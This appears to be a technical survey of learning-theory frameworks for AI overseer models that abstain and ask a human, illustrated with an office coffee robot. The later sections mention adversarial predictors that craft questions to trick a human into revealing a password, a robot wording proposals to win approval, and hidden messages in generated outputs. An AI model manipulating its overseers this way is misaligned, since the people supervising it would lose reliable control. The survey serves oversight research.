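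K also matches the eluder dimension, a quantity from the theory of exploration in reinforcement learning. The eluder dimension of a class is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which each answer is still uncertain after all the earlier answers are known. For approve-or-reject rules and noise-free answers, comparing the definitions shows that this length is exactly the most abstentions an opponent can force on a KWIK learner. Results about the eluder dimension therefore apply to KWIK too.

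Hanneke (2024), in *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension*, proves that the eluder dimension of a class H of approve-or-reject rules lies between log₂|H| and |H| − 1. For a million hypotheses, that is anywhere from 20 to 999,999. The lower limit holds because the opponent can pick any disputed input and give the answer on which at least half of the remaining hypotheses agree, which eliminates at most half of them each time. If H is infinite, one of the two answers always leaves infinitely many hypotheses, so the opponent never has to stop. Arbital had observed that it is hard to show KWIK-learnability for anything more complicated than a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors. For approve-or-reject rules, Hanneke's result implies that no infinite class has a finite KWIK bound.

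The linear learner needs only d abstentions, even with infinitely many hypotheses, because it receives numbers. If the manager gives an exact annoyance score, each useful answer removes one dimension from the set of possible weights. If she only says "approve" or "reject" by comparing that score with a private limit, her answer shows only which side of the limit the movement falls on. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021) note in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* that the eluder dimension of linear classifiers is infinite. A KWIK learner can therefore easily learn the manager's judgement from her scores but not from her verdicts. A developer could ask for scores, although real people's scores are noisy.

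The number of rules in a finite class doesn't by itself determine how many times a learner may have to abstain. Li, Foster and colleagues show that parity rules, which depend on whether an even or odd number of features from a hidden list is present, have an eluder dimension of at most n for n features. With 40 features there are about a trillion parity rules and just as many lists of required conditions, but learning a parity rule takes at most 40 abstentions, while learning a list of conditions can take over a million. Unfortunately, people are much more likely to judge by lists of conditions than by parity.

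The same authors identify two patterns, at least one of which appears in every class of approve-or-reject rules that can force many abstentions. In the first, as with the coffee machine's switches, each of many rules differs from a base rule on a single input. In the second, as with the fill levels, the rules form a sequence of cut-offs. The sizes of the largest examples of these patterns in a class are its star number and threshold dimension, respectively. They prove that the eluder dimension is at most 4 to the power of the larger number, so a class that can force a million abstentions must contain one of the patterns with a size of at least ten.

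Neural networks contain many examples of the first pattern. A ReLU unit, a common building block, computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and replaces negative results with zero. With suitable weights, its output is zero almost everywhere, with a small bump in one direction. Li, Foster and colleagues show that many such bumps fit side by side without any one covering the peak of another. With 20 inputs and bumps 0.1 high, at least 5¹⁰ of them fit, or about 9.8 million. An opponent can show the learner each peak in turn and answer "zero" every time. A KWIK learner whose predictions must be accurate to better than 0.05 has to abstain every time, since the true function's bump might be at the next peak. This is a worst case for a single unit, and a reward model has many units.

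Such lower bounds rely on an opponent who chooses the inputs, and some weaker guarantees avoid them by assuming that most inputs are random.

### A true rule outside the class

Even a learner with few hypotheses can fail if none of them is right. Suppose a model can observe whether a movement is slow (feature 1), is quiet (feature 2), brings the coffee closer (feature 3) or breaks something (feature 4). The class H contains three hypotheses, "approve if and only if feature j is present", for j = 1, 2 and 3. The manager approves slow movements unless they break something. Her rule is not in H because no hypothesis uses feature 4.

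1. The robot proposes a movement with feature 1 alone. The first hypothesis predicts "approve" and the other two predict "reject", so the model abstains.
2. The manager approves, which eliminates the second and third hypotheses.
3. With one hypothesis left, there can be no more disagreement, so the model never abstains again.
4. The robot proposes a slow movement that will knock over the vase. The model approves it.

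The model will also predict approval for every later movement of this kind, and nothing will correct it because it no longer makes queries. Its query count looks excellent, since it abstained only once and enumeration permitted two abstentions.

With approve-or-reject verdicts, enumeration can never detect that the true rule is missing from H. The learner would know this if an answer eliminated every hypothesis, but it asks only when some hypotheses predict "approve" and others "reject", so at least one survives either answer. It could discover the problem only by sometimes asking when all its hypotheses agree. Suppose that the manager checks a random 1% of the model's predictions, and that one proposal in 10,000 is a slow movement that breaks something. At 1,000 proposals a day, she would find the first one after about 1,000 days on average, by which time the robot would have made roughly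 a hundred such movements.

The original definition of KWIK by Li and colleagues allows for a true rule outside H, but it keeps the limit on abstentions and drops the requirement that predictions be accurate. The learner can therefore abstain at most B times, however badly its hypotheses fit. For safety, we would want an overseer model to stay accurate and abstain more often instead.

A developer could try to prevent the failure by enlarging H, for example by letting each hypothesis forbid any combination of 40 features. This would cover the vase, but rules of this form are conjunctions, so an opponent could again force more than a million abstentions. A richer class is less likely to leave out the true rule but requires more queries, and the developer may still have missed a feature the manager cares about.

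Zhang and Chaudhuri study the case where the true rule differs from some hypothesis in H on at most l inputs. They prove that if the learner may make fewer than l mistakes, an opponent can in some cases force any number of abstentions, even when H contains a single hypothesis. Suppose that hypothesis is "approve everything", and the manager objects to one action out of infinitely many. A learner that may never be wrong has to ask about every new action, because any of them could be the exception. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that randomizing the predictions doesn't help.

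If the learner is allowed k mistakes, and k is at least the number of exceptions l, then for a finite hypothesis class H the total number of mistakes and abstentions is at most e(k + 1)·|H|^(1/(k+1−l)), where e is about 2.718. With a million hypotheses, one exception and two permitted mistakes, the bound is about 8,155. That may be acceptable for a manager with one or two odd exceptions. A feature that the developer overlooked is much worse, because every different input with that feature counts as a separate exception. If 20 other binary features can vary freely, there are 1,048,576 different slow movements that break something, and the theorem applies only if the learner is allowed at least that many mistakes.

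### Agnostic KWIK learning

Szita and Szepesvári weakened the realizability assumption in another way. In their agnostic version of KWIK, the learner doesn't assume that any hypothesis is exactly right, so its predictions are allowed larger errors.

An adapted form of enumeration works in a simple case without noise. Suppose the manager gives annoyance scores, and the best hypothesis in H is never off by more than D. The learner keeps every hypothesis that has been within D of all her answers so far. If the remaining predictions for a new input span at most 2(D + ε), the learner outputs their midpoint. Otherwise it abstains. The learner never eliminates the best hypothesis, so the midpoint is within D + ε of that hypothesis's prediction and within 2D + ε of the manager's score. When the learner abstains, the highest and lowest predictions are so far apart that her answer must be more than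 D away from at least one of them. Each abstention therefore eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times, as before.

With D = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, each prediction is within 1.1 points of the manager's score, which could be good enough on a scale from 0 to 10. But D is the largest error on any input, including unseen ones. If every hypothesis gives the broken vase a score of 0 and the manager would give it 9, then D is at least 9 and the guarantee permits an error of more than 18 points. If D were set to 0.5 anyway, the learner would confidently predict 0. The method therefore works only when the class is at most slightly wrong on every input.

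Szita and Szepesvári show that an efficient agnostic learner still leads to efficient reinforcement learning, so the weaker requirement is enough for KWIK's original purpose. They also find that agnostic learning can be substantially slower than standard KWIK learning, even on simple problems.

*Online Learning with Abstention* also drops the realizability assumption, and bounds the learner's regret, which is the amount by which its total loss exceeds that of the best rule in its class. If every rule in the class predicts approval for knocking over the vase, a learner can have zero regret and still predict approval for it.

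## Can weaker guarantees cover richer models?

KWIK requires the learner to handle any sequence of inputs and never make an inaccurate prediction. Newer frameworks relax at least one of these requirements. Some assume that most inputs are random, some allow mistakes that do little harm, and some guarantee only a low error rate.

When inputs are random, the usual measure of a hypothesis class is its VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class shatters. A class shatters a set if it contains a rule for every possible pattern of answers to the inputs in that set. For example, the rules that approve filling a mug up to some cut-off shatter any single fill level, but no two levels, because no such rule approves the higher one and rejects the lower. Their VC dimension is therefore 1, even though an opponent can make a KWIK learner abstain on fill levels forever. The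 lists of 40 required conditions have a VC dimension of only 40, even though a KWIK learner may abstain over a million times when learning them.

### Random inputs with injected ones

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, keep the opponent but make some of the inputs random:

1. Before the run, the opponent chooses a distribution of ordinary ("clean") inputs and a true rule from the hypothesis class.
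2. In each round, the opponent either lets a random clean input through or injects any input it likes. It has to decide before it sees the clean one.
3. The learner predicts or abstains. Nobody tells it whether the input was clean.
4. The learner sees the correct answer.

The learner's error is the number of wrong predictions across all rounds plus the number of abstentions on clean inputs. Abstentions on injected inputs do not add to the error.

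With fill levels, enumeration is enough. The remaining rules disagree, and the learner abstains, only in the gap between the highest approved level and the lowest rejected one. The nth clean level can fall in this gap only if it is closer to the cut-off than all earlier clean levels on its side. Since the clean levels arrive in random order, the chance of this is at most 2/n. The expected number of abstentions over a million clean proposals is therefore less than 30. The opponent's injected levels can only narrow the gap.

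This cautious strategy fails for slightly richer classes. Suppose the manager approves only levels within some range, and she has rejected every level so far. The range might be narrow and contain the next level, so the learner has to abstain again. As Goel and colleagues explain, a learner that may never be wrong can keep its abstention rate low for every clean distribution only if the class has a finite star number, and even the class of ranges has an infinite star number. So the learner has to risk some mistakes to keep its abstention rate low.

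The algorithm of Goel and colleagues must be given the clean distribution. It measures the remaining uncertainty as the probability that the remaining rules shatter k random clean inputs. For each new input, it computes what this probability would be after each possible answer. If both values are at least 60% of the current one, the learner abstains. Otherwise it predicts the answer that would leave the higher value, so a mistake always cuts the probability to less than 60% of its current value. The algorithm starts with k equal to the VC dimension d and lowers k whenever the probability becomes negligible. Over T rounds, the expected number of mistakes is at most d² log T, and the expected number of abstentions on clean inputs is at most 6d. For d = 10 and a million proposals, these bounds are about 1,400 mistakes and 60 abstentions.

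Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improve on this by combining all values of k in a single quantity:

Θ(V) = ρ₀(V) + β·ρ₁(V) + β²·ρ₂(V) + … + β^d·ρ_d(V)

Here V is the version space, ρₖ(V) is the probability that V shatters k random clean inputs (ρ₀ is 1), and the developer chooses β. The learner abstains if each possible answer would leave more than three quarters of Θ. Otherwise it predicts the answer that would leave more of Θ.

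The bound on mistakes takes only a few lines. Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)^d. Each mistake removes at least a quarter of it, and it never falls below 1 because the true rule stays in V. The number of mistakes M therefore satisfies (3/4)^M · (1 + β)^d ≥ 1, which gives:

M ≤ d · log(1 + β) / log(4/3)

Both answers can leave more than three quarters of Θ only if the new input belongs to unusually many of the sets that V still shatters. A random clean input does so with probability at most 2/β, so the learner abstains on at most 2T/β clean inputs on average. With d = 10 and β = T = 1,000,000, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes and, on average, abstains on at most two clean inputs.

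The rule can make the learner predict approval for a fill level it has no evidence about, which matters for safety. Suppose clean fill levels are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the cut-off is somewhere between 20% and 60%, and β is 1,000. Then Θ is 1 + 1,000 × 0.4 = 401. If the robot proposes filling a mug to 30%, approval would leave cut-offs from 30% to 60% and a Θ of 301, while rejection would leave cut-offs from 20% to 30% and a Θ of 101. The learner predicts "approve". With this β, it starts to abstain on fill levels only when the undecided gap contains less than 0.1% of clean proposals.

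The same rule handles the vase well. If clean proposals never involve vases, and the manager's answer about the vase would reveal nothing about ordinary movements, then either answer leaves all of Θ, and the learner abstains. The learner therefore asks about strange inputs and guesses on ordinary ones where a mistake would teach it a lot. Blanchard and colleagues motivate their model with processors that guess which branch of a program will run next and start work on it early. A wrong guess by a processor wastes some computation, whereas one by an overseer model may lead to an overflowing mug or something worse.

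The guarantee also places a large burden on the manager. The model may abstain on any number of injected proposals, and for each one she must either reply or let the robot skip the action. If the clean distribution is known, the learner doesn't need her replies to learn, but, like a mistake-bound learner, it must find out about its mistakes.

### When the clean distribution is unknown

Few developers know the exact distribution of ordinary proposals. The learner can't safely estimate it from past inputs either, because the opponent may have injected most of them. For example, the opponent can repeat a settled proposal thousands of times, which makes undecided cases look rare.

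Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee that doesn't need this knowledge and covers every class with finite VC dimension d. It holds against an oblivious opponent, who fixes all the injected inputs and their positions before the run. For any α between 0 and 1/3, their learner makes on the order of T^(3α) mistakes and, ignoring logarithmic factors, d²·T^(1−α) abstentions on clean inputs. Blanchard and colleagues reduced these to T^α and d·T^(1−α), for any α from 0 up to 1.

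For d = 10 and a million proposals, ignoring constant factors, the newer formulas allow about 1,000 mistakes and 10,000 clean abstentions at α = 1/2, or about 32 mistakes and 316,000 clean abstentions at α = 1/4. At α = 1/4, the older formulas allow about 32,000 mistakes and give no useful limit on abstentions.

Blanchard and colleagues also prove that no learner can improve on these rates for all classes. Their opponent prepares several batches of inputs that look alike, each containing inputs on which any prediction is risky, and picks one batch at random to be the clean one. The learner can't tell which batch is clean, so it can't limit its predictions to the clean inputs. The result shows how fast errors must grow with T and d, but its constant is small. The proven minimum for mistakes and clean abstentions together is √(dT)/1024, or about 3 in the example.

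A robot that rephrases rejected proposals isn't oblivious, because it adapts to the verdicts. Yu and Blanchard do not settle whether learners can handle adaptive opponents for every class with a finite VC dimension. For linear classifiers with p features, Blanchard and colleagues give a bound that includes the term p⁵·log⁵T. With ten features and a million proposals, this term is about 50 billion, so the bound would hold even if the learner erred on every proposal.

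Large neural networks have a similar problem even if the opponent is oblivious or the learner knows the clean distribution. Their VC dimension d is finite, but it generally grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. For an overseer model with a billion weights, d alone is far larger than a million proposals. Such networks often learn from much less data than their VC dimension implies, but the bounds in these theorems don't account for that.

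### Abstaining on part or all of a batch

If the robot can submit a day's proposals together, the overseer model can compare them with its training data before it judges any of them. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, analyse this situation. The learner receives n inputs with correct answers from a training distribution P, and n inputs without answers from a test distribution Q, which may be completely different. It chooses a rule h and a set S of inputs on which to use it, and abstains on all others. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following must hold:

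(abstention rate on P) + (error rate on Q) ≤ ε

They call this PQ learning. It limits abstentions on P because no useful limit on Q is possible in general. For example, if every test input involves a vase, the learner may have to abstain on all of them. But if Q is close to P, abstentions on Q must be rare too.

Rejectron trains a classifier h on the answers as usual. It then searches the hypothesis class for a rule that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two differ, and it repeats the search until no such rule is left. The algorithm needs to see the test inputs together because an opponent who has found one mistake can submit it repeatedly, and each copy may look normal even though the cluster is conspicuous. In an experiment with handwritten letters, the training set contained only lower-case letters,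 while the test set also included either many copies of letters that the classifier misread or a mixture of capitals. A variant of the algorithm was highly accurate on the letters it classified and abstained mostly on the copies and the capitals.

The error ε falls in proportion to √(d/n), and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this rate is unavoidable under arbitrary shift. Without a shift, the error falls in proportion to d/n. For d = 10 and an error of 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms, the manager would have to judge about 100,000 training proposals under arbitrary shift, compared with 1,000 without a shift. She would not have to judge any test proposals for the model to learn.

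Like a PAC guarantee, this one allows a small error rate, and Rejectron looks for disagreement on many inputs, so a wrong verdict on one vase among 1,000 test proposals could go undetected. The method is better suited to cases where many of the test proposals involve vases. It also requires h* to be in the class and to stay the same between training and use. If the best rule in the class is wrong on up to a fraction η of inputs, no algorithm can in general keep the combined rate of errors and abstentions below the order of √η, which is about 10% for η = 1%.

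*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) studies a coarser decision, in which the learner accepts or refuses an entire batch. If it accepts, its predictions must be accurate on average. It must usually accept a batch that comes from the training distribution. In the office, a refusal would mean the manager has to review the whole day's proposals herself.

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that if the method has to work for every training distribution, this yes-or-no decision is computationally equivalent to choosing where to abstain. An efficient algorithm that accepts or refuses whole batches can be used to build one that decides input by input. Deciding input by input was already known to be intractable for linear classifiers, so deciding on whole batches is too. Efficient methods therefore need assumptions about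 the training distribution, even for simple model classes.

### Asking a mentor before a catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) allows mistakes but limits the damage they can do. In each round, an agent sees an input and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what she would do. For an overseer model, the actions could be "approve" and "reject".

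Each action has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened before. The agent never sees these payoffs. Its score is their product, the probability of getting through all T rounds without a catastrophe. An agent that runs a 0.1% risk in each of 1,000 rounds has an average payoff of 0.999 but a product of 0.37. The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

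The agent also needs some way to apply what the mentor did in one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization. If x is the current input and x′ an earlier one, then doing in x what the mentor would do in x′ changes the payoff by at most

L · (distance between x and x′)

compared with what she would do in x, where L is a constant. If she let the robot pass 30 cm from the edge of the counter, it is probably safe to let it pass at 29 cm. The assumption depends on how the inputs describe each situation. If they record only the path of the arm, a movement over an empty counter and the same movement through a vase are at distance zero, and no value of L can account for the difference in risk.

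Local generalization alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the query rate tends to zero, the worst-case regret tends to 1, even when inputs are random and the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the inputs into many small sections, with a different safe action in each. The payoffs change gradually within a section, as local generalization requires, so one wrong action does little harm. But an answer about one section gives no information about the next, and there are too many sections to ask about.

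Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, with L = 1 and inputs ranging from 0 to 1. A wrong action adds at most a 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe, and 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that guesses everywhere is wrong about 500,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−12.5), or four in a million. If it asked about half the sections, it would make half as many wrong guesses, but its chance would still be only about 0.2%.

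For a positive result, Plaut and colleagues add the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless. The class must have either a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension. In the second case, the inputs must also be random enough that no small region receives too large a share of them. The algorithm has two parts:

- A standard online-learning method called Hedge gives each candidate policy a weight, follows one chosen according to the weights, and sometimes asks the mentor at random to update them. This limits the number of mistakes.
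- Before acting, the agent looks for a similar input on which the mentor took the same action. If the nearest is more than a distance r away, it asks her. This limits the extra risk of each mistake to L·r.

The total extra risk is therefore at most about L·r times the number of mistakes. Plaut and colleagues choose a smaller r for longer runs, so both the regret and the query rate tend to zero as T grows. This result compares runs of different planned lengths, so it doesn't mean that the total risk falls as a single run continues.

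The query rate can fall extremely slowly. If n numbers describe each input, the rate over T rounds is proportional to T^(−1/(4n+2)), leaving out other factors. With a million rounds, that is 10% for n = 1 but 72% for n = 10. The mentor also has to answer before the agent acts, and the agent's safety is measured against hers. If she would eventually cause a catastrophe, the agent can cause one too and still have almost no regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is nearly always safe.

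### Mistakes that can't be undone

An agent's actions usually affect the situations it meets later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the results to this setting. The paper illustrates the difficulty with an agent that has two untried actions. One leads permanently to "Heaven", with high rewards, and the other permanently to "Hell", with low ones. The agent can't safely try an action to see where it leads, because it can't come back.

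Some earlier definitions of regret compare the agent with a better policy only in the situations the agent actually reaches. Under these definitions, a robot that has destroyed the only coffee machine does as well from then on as the better policy, because neither can make coffee without one. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's rewards with those the mentor would have collected by acting from the same start, in which case she would still have a working coffee machine.

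They prove that an agent that reliably avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense also does well here. If, for every risk function that satisfies local generalization, the agent's total extra risk over T rounds is at most R, then its regret in rewards is at most (T + 1)·R. Since R tends to zero as T grows, so does the average regret per round. Both the average regret and the query rate fall in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), again leaving out other factors. With n = 10, reducing the query rate to 1% would take about 10⁴⁴ rounds.

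Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggest that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number of queries. They also point out that the algorithm must compute distances between situations perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which nobody has built.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the output of any model into a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It needs no hypothesis class and works even if the model is poor. A common version goes as follows:

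1. The developer sets aside 99 proposals that the manager has judged and that the model hasn't trained on.
2. For each one, the developer computes a score, 1 minus the probability that the model gave to her actual verdict. High scores mean that the verdict was surprising.
3. The 95th smallest score becomes the threshold.
4. For a new proposal, the set contains every verdict whose score would not exceed the threshold.

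If the threshold is 0.8, the set includes every verdict the model gives a probability of at least 0.2. When the model gives 0.7 to "approve" and 0.3 to "reject", the set contains both, and the overseer model abstains. When it gives 0.99 to "approve", the set contains only "approve".

The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 proposals (the 99 old ones and the new one) is equally likely. The new proposal's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The score has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, and when it is, the set contains the manager's verdict.

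Exchangeability fails if a vase appears only after calibration. The model may then give "approve" a probability of 0.99, and the prediction set will contain only the wrong verdict. Exchangeability also fails if a robot changes its proposals in response to rejections.

Even with exchangeability, the 95% coverage is an average over all proposals. Suppose 1% of them involve vases. If the sets contain the right verdict for 96% of the other proposals and for none of those with vases, overall coverage is just over 95%. A developer who expects vases could calibrate on those proposals separately, but would need enough judged examples.

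Average coverage can also hide errors among the predictions the overseer model acts on. A set that contains both verdicts is always right, so if half the sets contain both, the single-verdict sets can be wrong 10% of the time while overall coverage stays at 95%. Higher coverage requires more data. For 99.99%, the developer needs at least 9,999 judged proposals, because with fewer, the method can meet its guarantee only by always including both verdicts.

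### When the correct answer has to arrive

| Framework | Assumption about inputs | What the guarantee limits | When the human must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, known distribution | Clean inputs are random, and an opponent may inject others | Mistakes and clean abstentions | After each mistake |
| Injection, unknown distribution | The same, with injections fixed in advance for the general result | Mistakes and clean abstentions | After each prediction |
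| PQ learning | Training and test inputs come from two fixed distributions | Error rate in use and abstention rate on ordinary inputs | During training |
| Testable learning | The same | Error rate on accepted batches | During training |
| Asking a mentor | Similar inputs carry similar risks | Extra risk compared with the mentor | Before the action, when asked |
| Conformal prediction | Old and new inputs are exchangeable | How often the set misses the verdict | During calibration |

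The timing affects what a manager can realistically provide. Judging a batch of proposals in advance is easy to schedule. If she must answer before an action, the robot has to wait while she is in a meeting. Reporting every mistake afterwards is harder still, because she may not notice them all.

The main results of all these frameworks except conformal prediction also assume that the true rule or the mentor's policy belongs to a known class. An opponent can inject any inputs, but their answers must still follow the true rule. Conformal prediction covers whatever verdicts the manager gives, including bad ones. The mentor framework counts real catastrophes, but only those the mentor would have avoided. If she would approve switching on the kettle with the frayed cable, an agent that copies her incurs no regret.

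## Can disagreement among predictors show when to ask the human?

Most of the learners described so far work with hypotheses that they can list, count or describe with an equation. A large neural network trained on the manager's verdicts gives only predictions, but a developer can train several predictors, or weigh several models of the manager, and ask her when they disagree. This works only if at least one of them is right when the others are wrong.

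### One human answer a day

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, posed the problem for very powerful predictors in Arbital's *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*. Every day, a system answers 100,000 questions by predicting what a human would say, and the human has time to answer only one of them. The day goes well if all the predictions are acceptably good, and badly otherwise. The questions come from the same distribution every day. The problem is to choose which question the human should answer each day so that there are as few bad days as possible.

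Christiano measures predictions by their log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual answer. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and a probability of 1/1,024 costs 10 bits. He makes two assumptions:

- A predictor called GoodEnough makes acceptably good predictions. So does any predictor whose expected loss over a day is less than 1 bit above GoodEnough's.
- The predictor that the system actually uses, called Predict, never loses more than R = 10 bits more than GoodEnough in total, whatever data it receives.

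R limits the total error. On a bad day, Predict's expected loss over all 100,000 questions is at least 1 bit above GoodEnough's. If the human answers one question chosen at random, that question accounts on average for at least 1/100,000 of a bit of this excess. It can therefore take N·R = 1,000,000 bad days, or more than 2,700 years, to reach that limit.

Christiano doubts that any strategy can guarantee fewer than min(2^R, N) bad days. Suppose there are 1,024 equally probable models of the human, each of which makes one peculiar prediction and otherwise agrees with the rest. One model is right, even in its peculiar prediction, and Predict gets that question wrong every day until the human answers it. The human's one answer a day tests only one peculiar prediction, so reaching that question can take about 1,000 days. The limit is also about 1,000 here. R is 10 because a mixture that gives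 the right model a weight of 1/1,024 loses at most 10 bits more than that model alone. The limit is a conjecture, and Christiano would welcome any method whose number of bad days doesn't grow with N.

Such a method exists if Predict is an explicit mixture, a list of weighted hypotheses, and the good hypotheses hold at least 1/1,000 of the weight. Each day, the human answers the question that divides the hypotheses most evenly by weight. For simplicity, assume that the answers contain no noise and that Predict follows the weighted majority. On a bad day, the majority is wrong about some question that the good hypotheses get right, so the smaller side on that question has at least 1/1,000 of the original weight. The smaller side on the most evenly divided question must have at least as much. The human's answer eliminates the wrong side, as in version-space elimination, so each bad day removes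 at least 1/1,000 of the original weight, and there can be at most 1,000 bad days.

### Predictors that nobody can inspect

A neural network doesn't contain a list of its hypotheses, so nobody can look up which question divides them. One alternative is to have Predict generate questions that it will answer poorly. The human's answers quickly correct it on the questions it finds. It can also learn from failing to find others, though progress may be exponentially slower.

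It is hard to define "poorly". When the manager approves half of all second cups of coffee, Predict loses 1 bit on each, but so would GoodEnough. If Predict assigns a 99% probability to her approving the movement that breaks the vase, and she rejects it, Predict loses 6.6 bits, most of which a better predictor would have avoided. Only the gap between the two predictors' losses matters, and computing it requires GoodEnough. A search for questions with a high expected loss under Predict would find the second cups but miss the vase, because Predict's expected loss on the vase is low. Christiano found that none of the usual criteria for choosing questions seemed to work in the worst case. He was willing to assume an idealised predictor that could reason about its own future predictions, because even a solution for that case would rule out a proof that the problem is impossible for realistic predictors.

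He also describes a harder version, in which the questions form a tree. Suppose someone asks the system how many prime numbers have 100 binary digits. A human could answer by asking how many start with 10 and how many start with 11, and the system answers each of those questions by predicting what a human would say after asking about still longer beginnings. The tree has one question for every string of up to 100 bits, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰ questions. The system would never reach most of them in a day, but a bad prediction about one can still spoil the final answer. If the system would give an absurdly large number for primes that start with 100100, and can predict that it would, the error spreads to its answer about 10010, and so on up to the original question. The N·R bound is useless for a tree of this size. Christiano considers this version much harder to solve, and thinks an impossibility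 result would be a real challenge to his plan of building up answers from predicted answers.

### Questions that arise anyway

Searching for disagreement can be dangerous, as Jessica Taylor explains in *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*. She considers n predictors, one of which is good, while the others may be arbitrarily bad. A bad predictor could deliberately disagree with the good one about a strange question that harms the human who reads it. A system that looks for disagreement will find that question and ask it. In the office, the question might be a proposal worded to trick the manager into giving away a password.

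Even without a hostile predictor, learners that choose their own questions often pick weird ones instead of informative ones, as Arbital notes. Taylor proposes taking questions only from the stream that the system has to answer anyway:

1. A question arrives, and the system must deal with it before it sees the next.
2. The system compares the predictions of those predictors that have scored well so far.
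3. If they differ significantly, it asks the human, outputs her answer, and scores every predictor on it.
4. Otherwise, it outputs the prediction they share.

A bad predictor can still wait for a particular question to come up, but it can't introduce one. Taylor argues that a question that arises naturally is unlikely to be harmful if the rest of the system is set up correctly. The questions an overseer model receives may not arise naturally, because they are proposals from another AI system. A robot that words its proposals to get them approved could supply the harmful question.

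The scheme also provides no control over when the human has to answer. The predictors may disagree while the robot is holding a full kettle over someone's lap, when waiting for the manager could be worse than either verdict. Taylor's partial solution is to predict which questions will come up and settle the disputed ones in advance, for example by showing the manager some likely proposals the evening before. The search for these questions has to be weak. It shouldn't examine the predictors' internals or go through a huge number of possibilities, because a powerful search would again let a bad predictor determine what she reads. But a weak search will miss rare disagreements, possibly including the one about the kettle. Taylor hoped for a proof that the scheme requires few questions, but did not give one.

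### Acting only as every leading model would

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proved that querying on disagreement can work for a system that imitates a human demonstrator. In the office, the demonstrator is the manager, and her actions are her verdicts. The imitator starts with a finite or countable list of models of her, each with a prior weight. For each proposal, it does the following:

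1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only verdicts that she gave herself.
2. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. For each possible verdict, it finds the lowest probability that any kept model assigns, and gives the verdict with that probability.
4. It uses whatever probability is left over to query her.

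Suppose the system has kept two models of the human. For the vase, one gives approval a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. The lowest probability for each verdict is 0.01, which leaves a 0.98 probability that the system queries her. For a second cup of coffee, both models give each verdict a probability of 0.5. The lowest probabilities add up to 1, so the system never queries and approves half of all second cups, as she does. It therefore queries when it lacks data, not merely because her answers vary.

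The theorems assume realizability, meaning that the true model of the manager is among the models the imitator considers. If the true model has prior weight w, the imitator always keeps it with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is 1/1,000 and the developer sets α to 1/100,000, that probability is at least 99%.

As long as the imitator keeps the true model, the lowest probability its models assign to a verdict can't exceed the manager's own probability of giving it. The imitator will therefore never approve a movement that she would never approve. If she would approve it with a small probability, an approval is at most twice as likely with the imitator running, counting the approvals she gives when it queries her. Over a long run, these factors of two can multiply, so the result for whole sequences of events is much weaker. Cohen and colleagues prove that the less likely an event is when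 she gives every verdict, the lower their limit on its probability when the imitator runs. But with the weights above, this limit is above 1, and so rules nothing out, unless the event's probability when she gives every verdict is less than about 10^(−1,500,000). The result also requires that people and surroundings react to a verdict in the same way whether she or the imitator gave it.

Queries become rarer over time. If θₜ is the probability of a query at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

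E[θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

This bound allows infinitely many queries, but the probability of querying must tend towards zero. With two verdicts and the same weights, the right-hand side is about 5 × 10¹⁹, so an imitator that receives 1,000 proposals a day could query the human about every one for more than 100 trillion years without exceeding it.

The theoretical bound on queries can be extremely loose. In a simulation where the bound was greater than 10⁴², the imitator made an average of 487 queries per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps. The demonstrator worked for a travel agency and picked restaurant features for three fussy clients, who would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes, but none did. A client needed a recommendation in only three eighths of the steps, so the imitator queried for about 4% of recommendations. However, the imitator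 had about half a million models of the demonstrator, and the true one was among them by design, which Cohen and colleagues concede is unrealistic in many applications.

### Outputs that several models would produce

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use agreement to choose outputs from k models, of which at least s are safe. Nobody needs to know which. Their method is meant for dangers that inspection can't reveal, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. It repeats two steps for up to r rounds:

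1. Pick one of the k models at random and sample an output y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each model gives to y. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these divided by the average of all k.

If it has accepted nothing after r rounds, it abstains. An output that only one model would produce is unlikely to be accepted, because the s smallest probabilities are close to zero.

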